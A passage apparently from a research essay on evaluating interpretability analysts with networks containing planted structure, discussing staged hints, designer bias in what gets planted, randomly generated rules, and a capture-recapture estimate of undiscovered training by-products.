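| Stage | What the analyst knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | The network predicts moves in a board game |
| 2 | Some moves that are legal in Othello are illegal here |
| 3 | The change depends on a pattern in one player's discs |
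| 4 | The pattern is one of 20 on a list |
| 5 | The pattern is a line of five, with labels for every position |

These stages follow the five levels of prior specification in reverse order, ending with the labels needed to train a probe.

The analyst would submit claims before receiving each hint and could not change them afterwards. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) has a similar rule for scientific problems whose answers nobody knows when the evaluation begins. The solver must commit to every claim before any answer is revealed, and the organisers fix the scoring in advance.

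The stage at which an analyst succeeds can matter more than the final total. Suppose one analyst finds one of six plants without hints and all six by the last stage, while another finds four without hints and five by the end. The first has the higher final score, but the second is probably better at open search. The evaluator should therefore report how many plants each analyst found at each stage.

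A hint about one plant may also draw attention to another. An AI analyst can start over for each plant, so that hints about one don't affect the search for the next. Human analysts can't forget the hints they have read, so they would need a different network for each set. Any claim about unlisted structure should come from the stage before the first hint, when the designer has influenced the search least.

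### Whether the designer has anticipated everything

A fundamental objection to planting structure in a testbed is that designers can only plant what they have thought of. This is true even when the analyst searches blind, so recall on a list of planted structures measures how well the analyst finds things that someone else had in mind.

How much this matters depends on how similarly the designer and the analyst think. In OpenHypBench, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the mechanisms, and all the analysts that used a language model used Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of these analysts could not run code and was given only the variables, summaries of their distributions and 1,000 rows of data, yet it recovered 33% of the planted mechanisms, compared with 51% for HypAgent.

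Careful reading of the data does not easily explain this. If half of the 1,000 customers fall on each side of a threshold and about half of all customers leave, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about three percentage points. The scoring requires an estimate of a six-point effect to be within about 0.6 points. Larger effects are easier to estimate, but the model probably often guessed what a similar model would have proposed. An analyst with no access to the data would provide a better baseline for guessing. A designer from a different background, either a person or another AI system, would also help.

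A program could also choose the planted rules at random, and nobody would look at the answer key until after the analysis. With 60 yes-or-no variables, there are 34,220 ways to choose three of them and 256 possible rules for turning three yes-or-no values into one. This gives about 8.8 million combinations, some of them equivalent, so a designer is unlikely to have thought of the one the program picked.

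Strictly speaking, such a rule is still anticipated structure, because it is in the answer key before the analysis begins. The designer has also specified what kind of rule it can be. A program that combines three of 60 variables will never produce a rotation on a circle or a property that none of the 60 variables captures. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) acknowledges a related limit in its test with planted interactions, which assumes that only a few interactions matter and that the right pairs are among the candidates. Real mechanisms may not satisfy either condition.

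Random rules may also be a poor model of what networks learn. Networks often have structure that makes sense once someone understands the task, as the "mine" and "theirs" encoding does. Mathematical or practical knowledge helped analysts recognise that structure, but would help little in finding an arbitrary rule. A test of only random rules could therefore favour exhaustive search over the insight that has led to discoveries. The designer would also have to check that each network had learned its rule, since a network might memorise examples or learn an approximation instead.

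By-products of training, such as the extra user messages in AuditBench, are closer to real discoveries because nobody planted them. An open evaluator can test claims about them like any other claim. If an analyst also claims to know the cause, the designer can remove that cause and retrain the network, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

However, the evaluator cannot calculate recall, because nobody knows how many by-products a network has. A partial solution is to estimate the number with a method ecologists use for animal populations. Suppose two analysts work independently on the same network. One makes 12 supported unlisted findings, the other makes 10, and they have 4 in common. The second analyst therefore found a third of what the first found. If the second analyst's 10 findings are also a third of everything there is to find, the total is 30. The two have found 18 between them, so about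 12 remain.

This estimate requires the analysts to be independent and every by-product to be equally easy to find, and neither is likely. If both analysts use sparse autoencoders, they will tend to notice the same prominent features. With 8 findings in common instead of 4, the estimate would fall to 15. The analysts would have found 14 of these and might conclude that they had missed only one, when they had missed everything their shared method could not detect. Very different methods would give a more reliable estimate, but it would probably still be too low.

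By-products can also be trivial, so they need the same test of added predictive value as other unlisted claims. The proposed design also requires a program that computes the property, which excludes any property that an analyst can recognise but not define. The designer could accept a collection of examples instead, like the chess positions from which grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts. A second analyst would study the examples and try to judge which new inputs have the property. If those judgements predicted the effects of editing the network, the finding could earn credit before anyone could define the property.
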